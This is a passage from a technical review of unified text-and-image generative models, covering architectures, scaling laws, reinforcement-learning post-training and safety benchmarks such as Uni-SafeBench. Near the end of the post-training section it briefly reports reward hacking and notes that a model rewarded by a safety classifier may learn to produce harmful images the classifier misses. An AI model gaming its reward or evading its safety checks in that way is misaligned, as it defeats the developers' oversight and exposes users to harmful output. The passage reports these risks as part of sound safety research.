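An experiment with NextFlow is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an intermediate version on a million examples in which written reasoning comes between the instruction and the image. Before this training, the model could mistakenly draw a red panda when asked for China's national treasure. Afterwards, it could first work out that the prompt meant a giant panda. Its score on the original version of WISE rose from 0.60 to 0.70. For comparison, *GPT-ImgEval* reported 0.80 for GPT-4o. One model did both the reasoning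 and the drawing, so the planner need not be a separate system.

### The case for hybrids

*Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) describes a hybrid model with two output heads. One predicts text tokens. The other, the flow head, generates images and video by flow matching on compressed, continuous representations instead of codebook entries.

During training, the researchers mix a clean image x₁ with random noise x₀:

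xₜ = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The flow head learns the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. The total loss combines the two tasks:

L = α · L_text + L_flow

L_text is the ordinary next-token loss, weighted by α, which the researchers initially set to 0.2. Text tokens depend only on what came before them, while all parts of an image can influence one another.

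The main argument for this design is that continuous representations avoid the loss of detail from rounding to a codebook. Developers of next-token models effectively accept this argument, since both Emu3.5 and NextFlow come with an optional diffusion decoder that redraws the picture from its tokens. In BAAI's reconstruction test, Emu3.5's diffusion decoder raised the accuracy of small text from 13% to 19% and of large text from 72% to 82%. But such a decoder can also invent detail. Zhang and colleagues warn that theirs may alter fine structures, which is a problem when a user wants to edit one corner of a photo or keep a face the same. They turned it off for their main results.

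They object that hybrids use one representation to understand images and another to generate them, which creates a gap between the two tasks. A model that has just generated an image must encode it again before it can continue from it. This objection applies more to Bagel, which uses separate representations, than to Show-o2. Xie and colleagues designed Show-o2 with a single visual representation for both tasks, though it still has two heads and two losses.

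Benchmarks do not settle the dispute. Bagel has the best GenEval score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but on PRISM-Bench, a wider test that includes style, composition and long prompts, it scores 65.1 to NextFlow's 78.8. Diffusion alone can't explain Bagel's lower score, because Qwen-Image also uses diffusion and scores 79.9. The models also differ in size, data and release date, so a fair test of their designs would need to hold those constant.

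### A whole picture in one pass

The model in *Jeveration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses all the tokens of a picture in a single pass through the network, rather than using next-token prediction or repeated denoising. It builds on Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reads text and images. The researchers left Qwen's weights unchanged and added small trainable adapters and new output heads.

The difficulty is that one prompt fits many pictures. Suppose a picture has only two tokens, one for each half of a dog, and that dogs are equally often black or white. A model that samples the two tokens independently will produce a dog of two colours half the time. In general, if c₁, …, c_N are the tokens and y is the prompt, the smallest possible gap between the true distribution and an independent model is

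Σᵢ H(cᵢ | y) − H(c₁, …, c_N | y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each half of the dog has one bit of uncertainty, but so does the whole dog, because the halves always match. The gap is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and training cannot remove it.

Liu and colleagues solve this by giving every position the same random input ξ, drawn afresh for each picture:

q(c₁, …, c_N | y) = E_ξ [ ∏ᵢ qᵢ(cᵢ | y, ξ) ]

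If ξ determines the colour of the dog, the two halves can match even though the model samples them separately. But a model that trains directly on example pictures learns to ignore ξ, because ξ is unrelated to any particular example. The researchers therefore first trained a model to fill in hidden tokens from visible ones, then used it to check whether the tokens of each generated picture fit together.

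Jeveration produces a 512-pixel image in 78 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H200 chip and scores 0.74 on GenEval. Janus-Pro-7B scores 0.80 but takes 9.5 seconds to produce a smaller image. The headline figure of 122 times faster comes from this difference, but Janus-Pro-7B is the slowest model in the comparison. SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion model that only generates images, scores 0.72 and takes 121 milliseconds to produce an image with four times as many pixels as Jeveration's. Jeveration also scores lower than Janus-Pro-7B on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts (78.2 against 83.9).

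Jeveration shows that a model trained to understand text and images can become a fast image generator without next-token prediction. But the generator no longer provides the exact likelihood that makes many language-model methods easy to apply, because an image's probability is an average over all possible values of the random variable ξ.

### What generates GPT-4o's images?

GPT-4o would be the most famous evidence for autoregressive image generation, but its design is unclear. OpenAI calls it autoregressive, while Zhang and colleagues list GPT Image 1, OpenAI's API name for the same image generator, as a diffusion model. *GPT-ImgEval* argues that it combines the two.

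The main evidence comes from a classifier that the researchers trained on 10,000 images from a next-scale model and 10,000 from a diffusion-based decoder, all made from GenEval prompts. It consistently put GPT-4o's images in the diffusion group. This is evidence against next-scale prediction, but the classifier could choose only between those two groups. Its training images included none from a model that predicts tokens in raster order and decodes them with an ordinary tokeniser, so the result is little evidence for or against that design.

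The other clues are weaker. GPT-4o sharpens blurry pictures even when a user asks for them back unchanged, which suggests a stage that increases resolution. The researchers support this by citing 99% accuracy for a detector of upscaling traces, but their own table gives 78%. They also suspect that GPT-4o uses continuous tokens, because it changes colours, lighting and faces when asked to change nothing. They expect discrete tokenisers to reconstruct images reliably, but those lose detail too, and any model that redraws the whole picture can introduce changes.

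The best guess is still that GPT-4o combines next-token prediction with diffusion, mainly because this also fits OpenAI's whiteboard diagram. Its GenEval score of 0.84 therefore can't be credited to either method alone. OpenAI may have changed the design in later image models.

### Video

VBench is a common benchmark for short generated videos. Its total score combines quality, which includes flicker and smoothness of motion, with how well the video matches the prompt. Quality has four times as much weight.

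OmniGen-AR predicts video tokens one after another, using the same codebook for images and video. Wang and colleagues report these VBench totals:

| Model | Parameters | VBench |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideo (autoregressive) | 9 billion | 67.01 |
| OmniGen-AR (autoregressive) | 0.5 billion | 74.72 |
| OmniGen-AR (autoregressive) | 1.5 billion | 80.02 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 (diffusion) | 1.1 billion | 79.76 |
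| CogVideoX (diffusion) | 5 billion | 81.91 |
| HunyuanVideo (diffusion) | 13 billion | 83.24 |
| Wan2.1 (diffusion) | 1.3 billion | 83.31 |

One of the figures for the larger OmniGen-AR seems to be a misprint, because its scores for quality (81.51) and prompt match (78.08) would give a total of 80.82, not the total reported. Whichever figure is wrong, the model scores far above CogVideo, an older autoregressive model six times its size, and about three points below Wan2.1, a diffusion model of similar size.

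These scores may come from very short clips. When Wang and colleagues added video to the training, they used nine-frame clips at a resolution of 512 pixels. A model that scores well on short clips may not be able to keep a scene consistent for a minute.

A model that predicts video frame by frame can also reach a low loss by copying, without learning what should move, because much of each new frame is identical to the last. To counter this, the researchers blocked the new tokens from using the earlier frame in a random 10% of training cases, which forced the model to rely more on the text. In a test of predicting the next frames of videos from a dataset it had not trained on, OmniGen-AR had a Fréchet video distance of 429, compared with 687 for VideoPoet, an 8-billion-parameter model from Google. This error score is a video counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

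The larger next-token models offer less evidence than their descriptions suggest. NextFlow's developers list video generation among its abilities, but they trained it on clips of at most five frames at 512 pixels, sampled at a base rate of one every two seconds, which is closer to a storyboard than a film. Emu3.5 generates keyframes, and its separate video decoder started from Wan2.2, an existing video diffusion model. BAAI trained this decoder mainly on clips of up to five seconds and fine-tuned it at 1,080 pixels. Much of Emu3.5's ability to produce smooth motion therefore probably comes from video diffusion.

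BAAI tested the keyframes but not the finished videos. In tasks where the user explores an imagined place step by step, ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's sequences above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's in 66% of cases. That is a good result for planning a sequence of scenes, but the comparison was with an image model, so it doesn't show how Emu3.5 compares with a video generator.

The video models that Wang and colleagues compared all date from 2025 or earlier. Their results show that next-token prediction can produce short videos about as well as some small diffusion models, but not how it compares with the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

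### Does the model still write as well?

A model unifies text and images only if it can still write and reason after learning to produce images. Nemotron-Labs-Image provides no evidence of this, because NVIDIA trained and tested it only on producing images. The training of Emu3.5 and NextFlow did include text, and NextFlow's included mathematical problems chosen to preserve reasoning. But the tests in *Emu3.5* and by Zhang and colleagues cover pictures, editing, mixed sequences and image understanding, not pure text, so they don't show how well the models kept their ability to write and reason.

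The closest evidence comes from MMMU, a set of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, which tests whether models can still understand images. NextFlow scored 37.1 after extra training on 40 million examples, about the same as LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that scored 36.4. Xie and colleagues list higher scores for two other unified models, Show-o2 (48.9) and Bagel (55.3), and a lower one for Emu3 (31.6).

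Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for NextFlow's weakness. They had little good data for image understanding and used hardly any of it late in pre-training. They also found that understanding and generating images competed for capacity in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they increased the extra training from 0.7 million to 40 million examples, the score for reading charts rose from 18.7 to 57.7, but the MMMU score rose only from 35.1 to 37.1. They expect larger models to ease the competition. In a small experiment, they also improved image quality by using a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network.

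Xie and colleagues tried to protect Show-o2's language ability from the start of training. They warn that learning to generate images can erode this ability unless the training also includes a great deal of good text, which is expensive to collect. They therefore first trained only the new visual parts, on about 66 million pairs of images and captions, and left the language model unchanged. They then trained the whole model on a smaller set of high-quality data. This approach limits the damage but does not rule it out, because the second stage still changes the language model's weights.

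Jeveration provides the strongest guarantee that text ability is preserved, because its original Qwen3.5-4B weights never change. Adapters let it produce pictures and other visual outputs, such as depth maps, and without them it writes exactly as before. Because the original weights are fixed, the language model itself also learns nothing from making pictures.

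## Do language-model methods for scaling and post-training work on images?

Developers can use methods from language models to plan, speed up and fine-tune an image model. The formulas stay almost the same, though their numerical settings often need to change. Whether the image model also becomes safer depends on what the developers reward.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Developers fit it to small training runs and use it to plan large ones. The usual form is

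L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text or a picture. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast. With α = 0.34, a typical figure for text, using ten times as many parameters reduces the second term to 46% of its earlier value. With α = 0.13, the term falls only to 74%.

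The law also shows how to divide a computing budget between model size N and number of training tokens D. Training computation C grows roughly as N × D. The loss for a given C is lowest when N is proportional to C^a and D to C^b, where a = β / (α + β) and b = α / (α + β). If α and β are equal, the model and the dataset should grow at the same rate.

### Fits for images and video

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers to predict images, video, captioned images and mathematical problems one token at a time. The loss followed a power law plus a constant for every kind of data. The images were small by current standards, at most 64 pixels square, and the videos were 16 frames long at the same resolution. The best model size for a compute budget C grew roughly as C^0.7 in each case, which implied using most extra compute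 to make models larger.

These experiments also showed that loss does not fully measure what a model has learned. When the researchers fine-tuned their image generators to classify photographs, performance kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the generation loss had almost stopped falling.

Tian and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 12 next-scale prediction models with 18 million to 2 billion parameters. Loss against model size was almost a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a correlation of about −0.998. With ten times as many parameters, the fitted loss on the finest grid fell by 41%, but the share of tokens the model predicted wrongly fell by less than 4%. This is plausible because many different tokens would do equally well for a patch of grass, so a better model can spread its probability over the plausible ones without guessing the exact token much more often. The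 models generated pictures from ImageNet categories, so the fit doesn't cover text prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. The models improved more slowly with scale on images than on text.

The newest scaling-law fit for a fully autoregressive design gives the opposite ranking. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens. They used Emu3.5's tokeniser for the images.

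Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found scaling exponents close to those of language models. But their models take images as input and output only text, so the similarity is weak evidence that image generation scales the same way.

The table lists the fitted exponents. A dash means the study expressed the dependence on data in another way or did not fit it separately.

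| Year of study | What the model predicts | α (model size) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | image tokens | 0.13–0.14 | – |
| 2020 | video tokens | 0.24 | – |
| 2023 | text | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2023 | image tokens | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2024 | image tokens, finest grid | 0.23 | – |
| 2025 | text, with images as input | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2026 | text | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2026 | image tokens with captions | 0.50 | 0.51 |

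The exponents for images range from 0.13 to 0.50, so a developer can reuse the method but not the numbers. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), the task and the data mainly determine the exponents, while the architecture mainly changes A and B. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients probably depend on the tokenisers they chose.

Images can be hard to predict even when the exponent is high. In the 2026 fit, E, the loss that even an ideal model would have, is 1.91 for text and 5.67 for images. Such a model would therefore typically give the correct text token a probability of about 1 in 7 and the correct image token about 1 in 290.

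Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law on three training runs that they had not used to fit it and that were larger or used a different data mixture. Eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. The exception was the text loss of a model that had trained on text alone and then switched to a mixture with only 20% text. That loss jumped and did not settle. This failure matters because many developers build image generators by continuing to train a language model.

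Scaling laws do not require next-token prediction of images, either. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted them to hybrid models that use flow matching for images. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that text loss, image loss and their weighted sum follow one consistent pattern in hybrid models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Predictable scaling is therefore a weak argument for choosing an autoregressive design over a hybrid.

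The two approaches may need different amounts of data. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the growth exponents for model size (a) and data (b) were both 0.50 for text and images, so model size and data should grow at the same rate. In Tong and colleagues' standard hybrid models, text was nearly balanced (a = 0.47, b = 0.53), but for images, data should grow faster than model size (a = 0.37, b = 0.63). As these models grow from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the ideal ratio of visual data to text would increase 51-fold. A mixture-of-experts design halved the gap between the text and image exponents. The two studies differ in their data and image representations as well as their loss functions, so diffusion may not be the cause of the imbalance.

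### Do text and images help or compete?

Training one model on two kinds of data could help, because each contains information about the other. It could also hurt, because both have to share the model's parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues put both effects into one formula:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

The bracket is the average loss of two separate models. Cᵢⱼ is the benefit of training on both modalities, and the last two terms are the harm from competition between them. Because only the harm shrinks with scale, a large enough model should pass a point, called the competition barrier, where joint training is better than separate training. For speech and text, the researchers used the formula to estimate this point at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion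 tokens, and it beat the separate models, as predicted. They did not run the same test for images and text.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect of each modality on the other separately. In their law, the useful amount of data for one modality is

D_eff = D · exp(v · h)

Here h is the other modality's share of the training tokens, and v is positive if that modality helps and negative if it interferes. The fitted v was −0.558 for the effect of images on text and −0.583 for the effect of text on images.

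The second figure combines two opposite effects. When the researchers fitted image understanding and image generation separately, text had a v of +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. In a training mixture with ten text tokens for every image token, h = 10/11 for the effect of text on images. Each image token is then worth about 1.44 tokens for learning to understand images, but only 0.52 for learning to generate them. The images reduce text's useful data by only about 5% in this mixture, because they make up a small share of the tokens.

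The modalities also compete for parameters. When a modality makes up 10% of the tokens, the fitted law gives the model an effective size of 66% of its actual size if that modality is text, and 47% if it is images.

Tong and colleagues found much less competition. With the same training computation, their standard hybrid model had a perplexity of 13.3 on ordinary web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The hybrid also scored higher than an image-only model on DPG-Bench, 0.622 to 0.598. In their mixture-of-experts version, text perplexity was slightly worse than in a text-only model, 12.3 compared with 12.0.

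The difference may come from how much the modalities share. Tong and colleagues either gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's knowledge, or let experts specialise in one modality during training. When they replaced shared feed-forward layers with separate ones, perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and image scores rose slightly. In Khandelwal and colleagues' models, the experts did not divide up by modality, and the researchers suspect that this sharing causes the loss of capacity. Competition between modalities therefore seems to depend on a model's design rather than being inevitable.

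The choice of training data also matters. Tong and colleagues found that adding captioned images made their model worse at predicting ordinary web text, while adding video without captions did not. They suspect that the captions caused the decline, rather than the pictures, because captions differ from ordinary web text. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture that included visual data did worse than text alone, even the one with uncaptioned video. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* criticizes several earlier studies for adding text-only data to captioned images, which lowered the share of paired examples but also increased the total amount of data, so their results cannot show which change mattered.

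Starting from a trained language model does not necessarily improve image generation much. *SimpleAR* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a small next-token image generator based on the Qwen language model. In an early comparison, a version that started from Qwen's weights scored 70.5 on DPG-Bench, while one that started from random weights scored 69.4. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's prompts are too simple for better language skills to raise the score much.

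### Faster generation with language-model software

Software for running language models also works for image tokens, because it only has to produce a sequence. The 2024 paper introducing LlamaGen, an early next-token image generator, reported speed-ups of 326% to 414% from such software.

A plain implementation of SimpleAR took 228 seconds to generate a 1,024-pixel image. Storing earlier results for reuse cut this to 150 seconds, and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, cut it to about 14 seconds. vLLM manages memory more efficiently and can process many requests together.

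Speculative decoding, in which a model guesses several tokens at a time and then checks them, carried over less well. Wang, Tian and colleagues used it to cut the number of steps from 4,096 to 2,034, but generation was no faster because their version could not reuse earlier results and had to reprocess the whole sequence at every step.

Fast generation matters for training as well as for users, because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate many images before it can learn from them.

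### Why the same objective works

Let x be a prompt, z = (z₁, …, z_T) the image tokens, and π_θ(z | x) the probability that a model with weights θ generates them. A reward function R(z) scores the finished picture. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ_z π_θ(z | x) · R(z)

To improve the model, training needs the gradient of J, which shows how the average reward changes with the weights. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient is

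∇J = E_z [ R(z) · ∇log π_θ(z | x) ] = E_z [ R(z) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ]

The last step uses the chain rule of probability to write the log-probability of a picture as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An autoregressive model already calculates these token probabilities as it generates a picture. Training can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling and scoring pictures, then use it to make the tokens of high-scoring pictures more likely.

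The gradient does not pass through the reward R, so the decoder and the judge that scores the picture can both be black boxes. Similarly, a language model can learn from a pass/fail test of whether its code runs.

### How NVIDIA trained its image model

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* describes how NVIDIA trained its image model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

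In each of 200 iterations, the model generated 32 candidate images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,536 images in total. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, judged each one against its prompt. The reward was

R = 0.7 · alignment + 0.3 · quality

The alignment score covers six aspects of how well the image matches the prompt, including counting, spatial relations, actions and written text. The quality score covers technical image quality. Both run from 0 to 1.

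GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which shows how candidate i compares with the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Every token in a picture receives the same advantage, because the judge scores only the whole picture.

The training objective compares the current model with the slightly older version that generated the pictures. For each token, the ratio of their probabilities is

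ρᵢ,ₜ = π_θ(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) / π_old(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Training maximises the average of this quantity over all the generated tokens:

min( ρᵢ,ₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ,ₜ, 0.80, 1.28) · Aᵢ )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.80 and 1.28. If a picture has a positive advantage, raising a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its old value does not improve the training objective further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.80 times its old value. These limits keep a single batch of pictures from changing the model too much.

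If all 32 candidates for a prompt are about equally good, the model learns very little from them. NVIDIA therefore kept a group of candidates only if its best and worst alignment scores differed by at least 2 points on the judge's original 10-point scale, and generated new groups until it had 48. Fewer groups passed as the model improved, so NVIDIA switched to harder prompts partway through.

A less obvious problem is that small differences in probability compound over long image sequences. NVIDIA used one program to generate pictures quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities. A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of 60 over 4,096 tokens. NVIDIA therefore calculated the average ratio per token between the two programs' probabilities, and discarded sequences where it fell outside 0.95 to 1.05.

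SimpleAR measures the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly, because Wang, Tian and colleagues tested the same models before and after GRPO. Their reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. GenEval rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.61 to 0.63 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With HPSv2, a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences, as the reward instead, the smaller model reached only 0.56 and the larger one did not improve. CLIP's larger gains are unsurprising, since GenEval also measures whether a picture matches its prompt.

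### Two meanings of alignment

In these image papers, alignment means that the picture matches the prompt, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system behaves as its developers or users intend, including by avoiding harm. These goals can conflict when someone asks for a picture that the model should not make, because the picture that best matches the prompt is also the most harmful.

An invented example shows what NVIDIA's reward would do in that case. Suppose a model generates four candidates for a prompt, all with a quality score of 0.8. The first matches the prompt best but shows banned content. The last two columns show what happens if the developers subtract 1 from that candidate's reward.

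| Candidate | Alignment | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (banned content) | 0.9 | 0.87 | +1.34 | −0.13 | −1.65 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.73 | +0.45 | 0.73 | +0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −1.34 | 0.45 | +0.12 |

The model learns to avoid banned content only if the reward penalises it. Training without the penalty makes the banned picture more likely, while adding the penalty to the reward, with the same optimiser, makes that picture less likely and all the others more likely, even the one that barely matches the prompt.

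A penalty for banned content affects training only if some candidates show that content and others don't. If all four candidates show it and each loses 1 point, the mean also falls by 1 and the advantages don't change. The model therefore needs to produce a safe picture at least occasionally, and the training prompts need to include some that lead it to produce unsafe ones. A model that can output only image tokens would still learn to draw something harmless rather than decline in words.

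NVIDIA also trained without a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Many GRPO setups include such a penalty, and Wang, Tian and colleagues used one. Without this penalty, the objective does nothing to preserve earlier behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as any caution the model had.

### Putting safety into the training signal

*VCE* (2025) trains an autoregressive image model on safety preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward. It uses pairs of outputs, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

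−log s( β · [ log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here p_ref is the model before this training, β controls how strongly the pairs affect the new model, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the new model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than p_ref did.

The formula applies to image tokens unchanged, but training with it can collapse. Each logarithm is a sum over all the tokens, and a picture has thousands. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model gives every token of the preferred output 1% more probability, while the probabilities for the rejected output stay the same. For a written answer of 100 tokens, the number inside s is 0.1 and s is 0.52, barely above its starting value of 0.5. For a picture of 4,096 tokens, the number is 4.1 and s is 0.98, so the preference counts as nearly learned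 after a tiny change.

*VCE* solves this by averaging over the tokens instead of summing. If both pictures have the same number of tokens, this is the same as dividing β by that number, so the fix is closer to a new setting for β than a new method. The researchers also remove some words from the prompts during training, which makes the model learn from the difference between the two pictures and not just from forbidden words, which users could easily replace with synonyms.

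Other researchers do put safety directly into a reward, but not always to train the image model. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the reward

R = S_toxic + β · S_align

S_toxic is 1 minus a classifier's score for inappropriate content, so a higher value means safer output. S_align is the CLIP score for the original prompt. The reward is used to train a model that rewrites prompts, which can protect people who use the whole system. But the image model itself is unchanged, so anyone with direct access to it can skip the rewriting.

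*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains the image model itself using GRPO and a safety reward, but that model uses diffusion. CLIP represents images and text as points in a shared space, and the reward treats safety as a direction in that space, so the researchers did not have to train a separate safety judge. They report that the model did better on standard safety benchmarks than with supervised fine-tuning or methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and that it still drew harmless subjects well.

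*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that monitors images during generation and steers requests for explicit pictures towards safe ones. It reports a strong defence even against attacks that start partway through generation. Safety rewards do not depend on next-token prediction.

### Do these methods favour autoregressive models?

Developers of diffusion models use the same family of methods. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) lists earlier uses of DPO, PPO and GRPO, a simplified form of PPO, in text-to-image generation. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), DanceGRPO applies GRPO to diffusion and flow-matching models for images and video.

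The main extra work is to obtain probabilities. A flow-matching model normally moves from noise to image along a fixed path:

x_next = x + v_θ(x, t) · Δt

Once the starting noise is known, nothing is random, so there is no probability for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding fresh noise at every step and adjusting the path to compensate:

x_next = m_θ(x, t) + s · ε

Here m_θ is the adjusted position, s sets the amount of noise and ε is a random draw from a normal distribution. Each step now has a probability that the developer can calculate:

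log p(x_next | x) = −‖x_next − m_θ(x, t)‖² / (2s²) + constant

GRPO can then treat the steps of this path like tokens. The probability of the finished picture is still unknown, because many paths can lead to the same picture. But the gradient formula works just as well with the probability of the path the model took.

DPO is harder to adapt to diffusion models than GRPO, because it starts from pairs of finished pictures and uses the probability that the model would produce each one. An autoregressive model can calculate this exactly for the pictures' tokens. Diffusion-DPO, the best-known adaptation, approximates it by adding noise to both pictures and comparing how much the new model improves on the old one at removing the noise from each. The exact likelihood of an autoregressive model is therefore a bigger advantage for DPO than for GRPO.

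Autoregressive and diffusion models also differ in how much computation they need. An autoregressive model is slow to generate a picture but quick to score it afterwards, because a transformer can calculate the probabilities of all 4,096 known tokens in a single pass. A diffusion model generates a picture in far fewer steps (Tong and colleagues use 25), but each step processes the whole image, and training on all 25 steps takes 25 passes instead of one.

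For autoregressive models, generation is the bottleneck. Generating the 1,536 pictures in one of NVIDIA's iterations one at a time would take almost six hours at SimpleAR's speed with vLLM, and four days with the plain implementation. NVIDIA spread the work over 256 chips and ran generation, judging and training at the same time.

Exact probabilities have not made GRPO training reliable. *STAGE* (2025) describes GRPO for autoregressive image models as inefficient, unstable and poor at generalising. *The Image as Its Own Reward* also reports instability in GRPO for image generation, as well as reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without making better pictures. A model trained with a safety classifier as its reward may likewise learn to produce harmful pictures that the classifier misses.

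## Does a language model keep its text safety after it learns to make images?

Most of the open models that researchers have tested lose some of their text safety after learning to make images. Three unified models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including Bagel, all responded safely to fewer harmful text requests than the original model did. Learning to make images may not have caused the loss, because further training on ordinary text can have a similar effect.

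### How Uni-SafeBench works

These results come from Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. It contains 2,939 harmful requests, of which 630 are for text, 390 are for a new image and 229 are for a change to an existing image. The other 1,690 are questions about a picture. In some, both the picture and the question are harmful, and in others only one is. In the rest, each looks harmless alone, but the two are harmful together.

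The researchers tested 16 models: two that handle only text, three that read images but cannot make them, and 11 unified models. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, judged the responses. It first summarised the harmful intent of each request, then rated the response twice, once against that intent and once without seeing the request. A response counted as safe only if it passed both checks. Advice to open a panel and disconnect the red wire, for example, is harmless by itself but dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment.

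The judge agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time on each check. Peng and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a much larger judge. The text results changed little, with the share of answers rated unsafe in context going from 46.3% to 49.0% for Bagel and from 25.7% to 21.0% for Tar-7B. But the share of Bagel's generated images rated unsafe nearly doubled, from 20.7% to 39.9%. The researchers conclude that their original scores are unlikely to overstate safety, but the larger judge's results suggest that they do for images.

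### Text safety before and after

The table shows results on the 630 text requests for models that started from a safety-trained Qwen model. A dash means Peng and colleagues give no figure.

| Model | Starting point | Safe responses | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 98.1% | 27.3% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | 51.9% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 30.8% |
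| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 96.5% | – |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% | 50.3% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7% | 42.7% |

All five unified models are less safe than the language model they came from, by 9 to 47 percentage points. In the only family with two sizes, the larger model, Tar-7B, lost far more safety than Tar-1.5B. Refusal rate is a poor guide to safety. Show-o2 refused almost twice as often as Qwen but still gave more harmful answers, because many of Qwen's safe responses contained no explicit refusal.

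Adding a picture to the request can make a model's responses less safe. Bagel responded safely to only 38.5% of harmful questions paired with harmless pictures. Qwen2.5-VL, a safety-trained model that reads images but does not make them, responded safely to 95.8%. Sixty of these questions concerned illegal activities, and Bagel responded safely to four of them.

Across the tasks each model could do, Show-o2 was safe in 68.9% of cases, Tar-7B in 67.9%, Janus-Pro in 57.5%, Bagel in 53.1% and Emu3 in 38.8%. The closed models scored much higher, with GPT-4o at 94.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 87.2%, but GPT-4o's score excludes making and editing images, which Peng and colleagues could not test. On the five tasks that both closed models attempted, Gemini averaged 94.0%, about the same as GPT-4o, while Bagel averaged 52%. The closed models' scores describe whole products, including any filters,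 so they do not show how much safety the models themselves kept.

Gemini's overall score is lower because of its images. It was safe on 99.0% of text requests, 66.9% of requests for new images and 52.4% of requests for edits. It refused 22.3% of the requests for new images and 35.8% of those for edits. The eight open models that could generate images refused none of the 390 requests for new ones, and Bagel and Tar-7B, the only open models that could edit images, refused no requests for edits. The judge's instructions for pictures have no label for a refusal, so apparently a model's refusal is counted only if it answers in words, which the open models' image pipelines do not allow.

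An image can therefore count as safe because the model failed to draw what the user wanted. JanusFlow responded safely to 16.2% of text requests and 76.2% of image requests, the best image result among the open models, but it was the worst of them at following complex image prompts. This may be why Lee and colleagues found image tasks less safe than text tasks in nearly all models, while only half the open models in Uni-SafeBench were less safe on image tasks.

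### The first word of an answer

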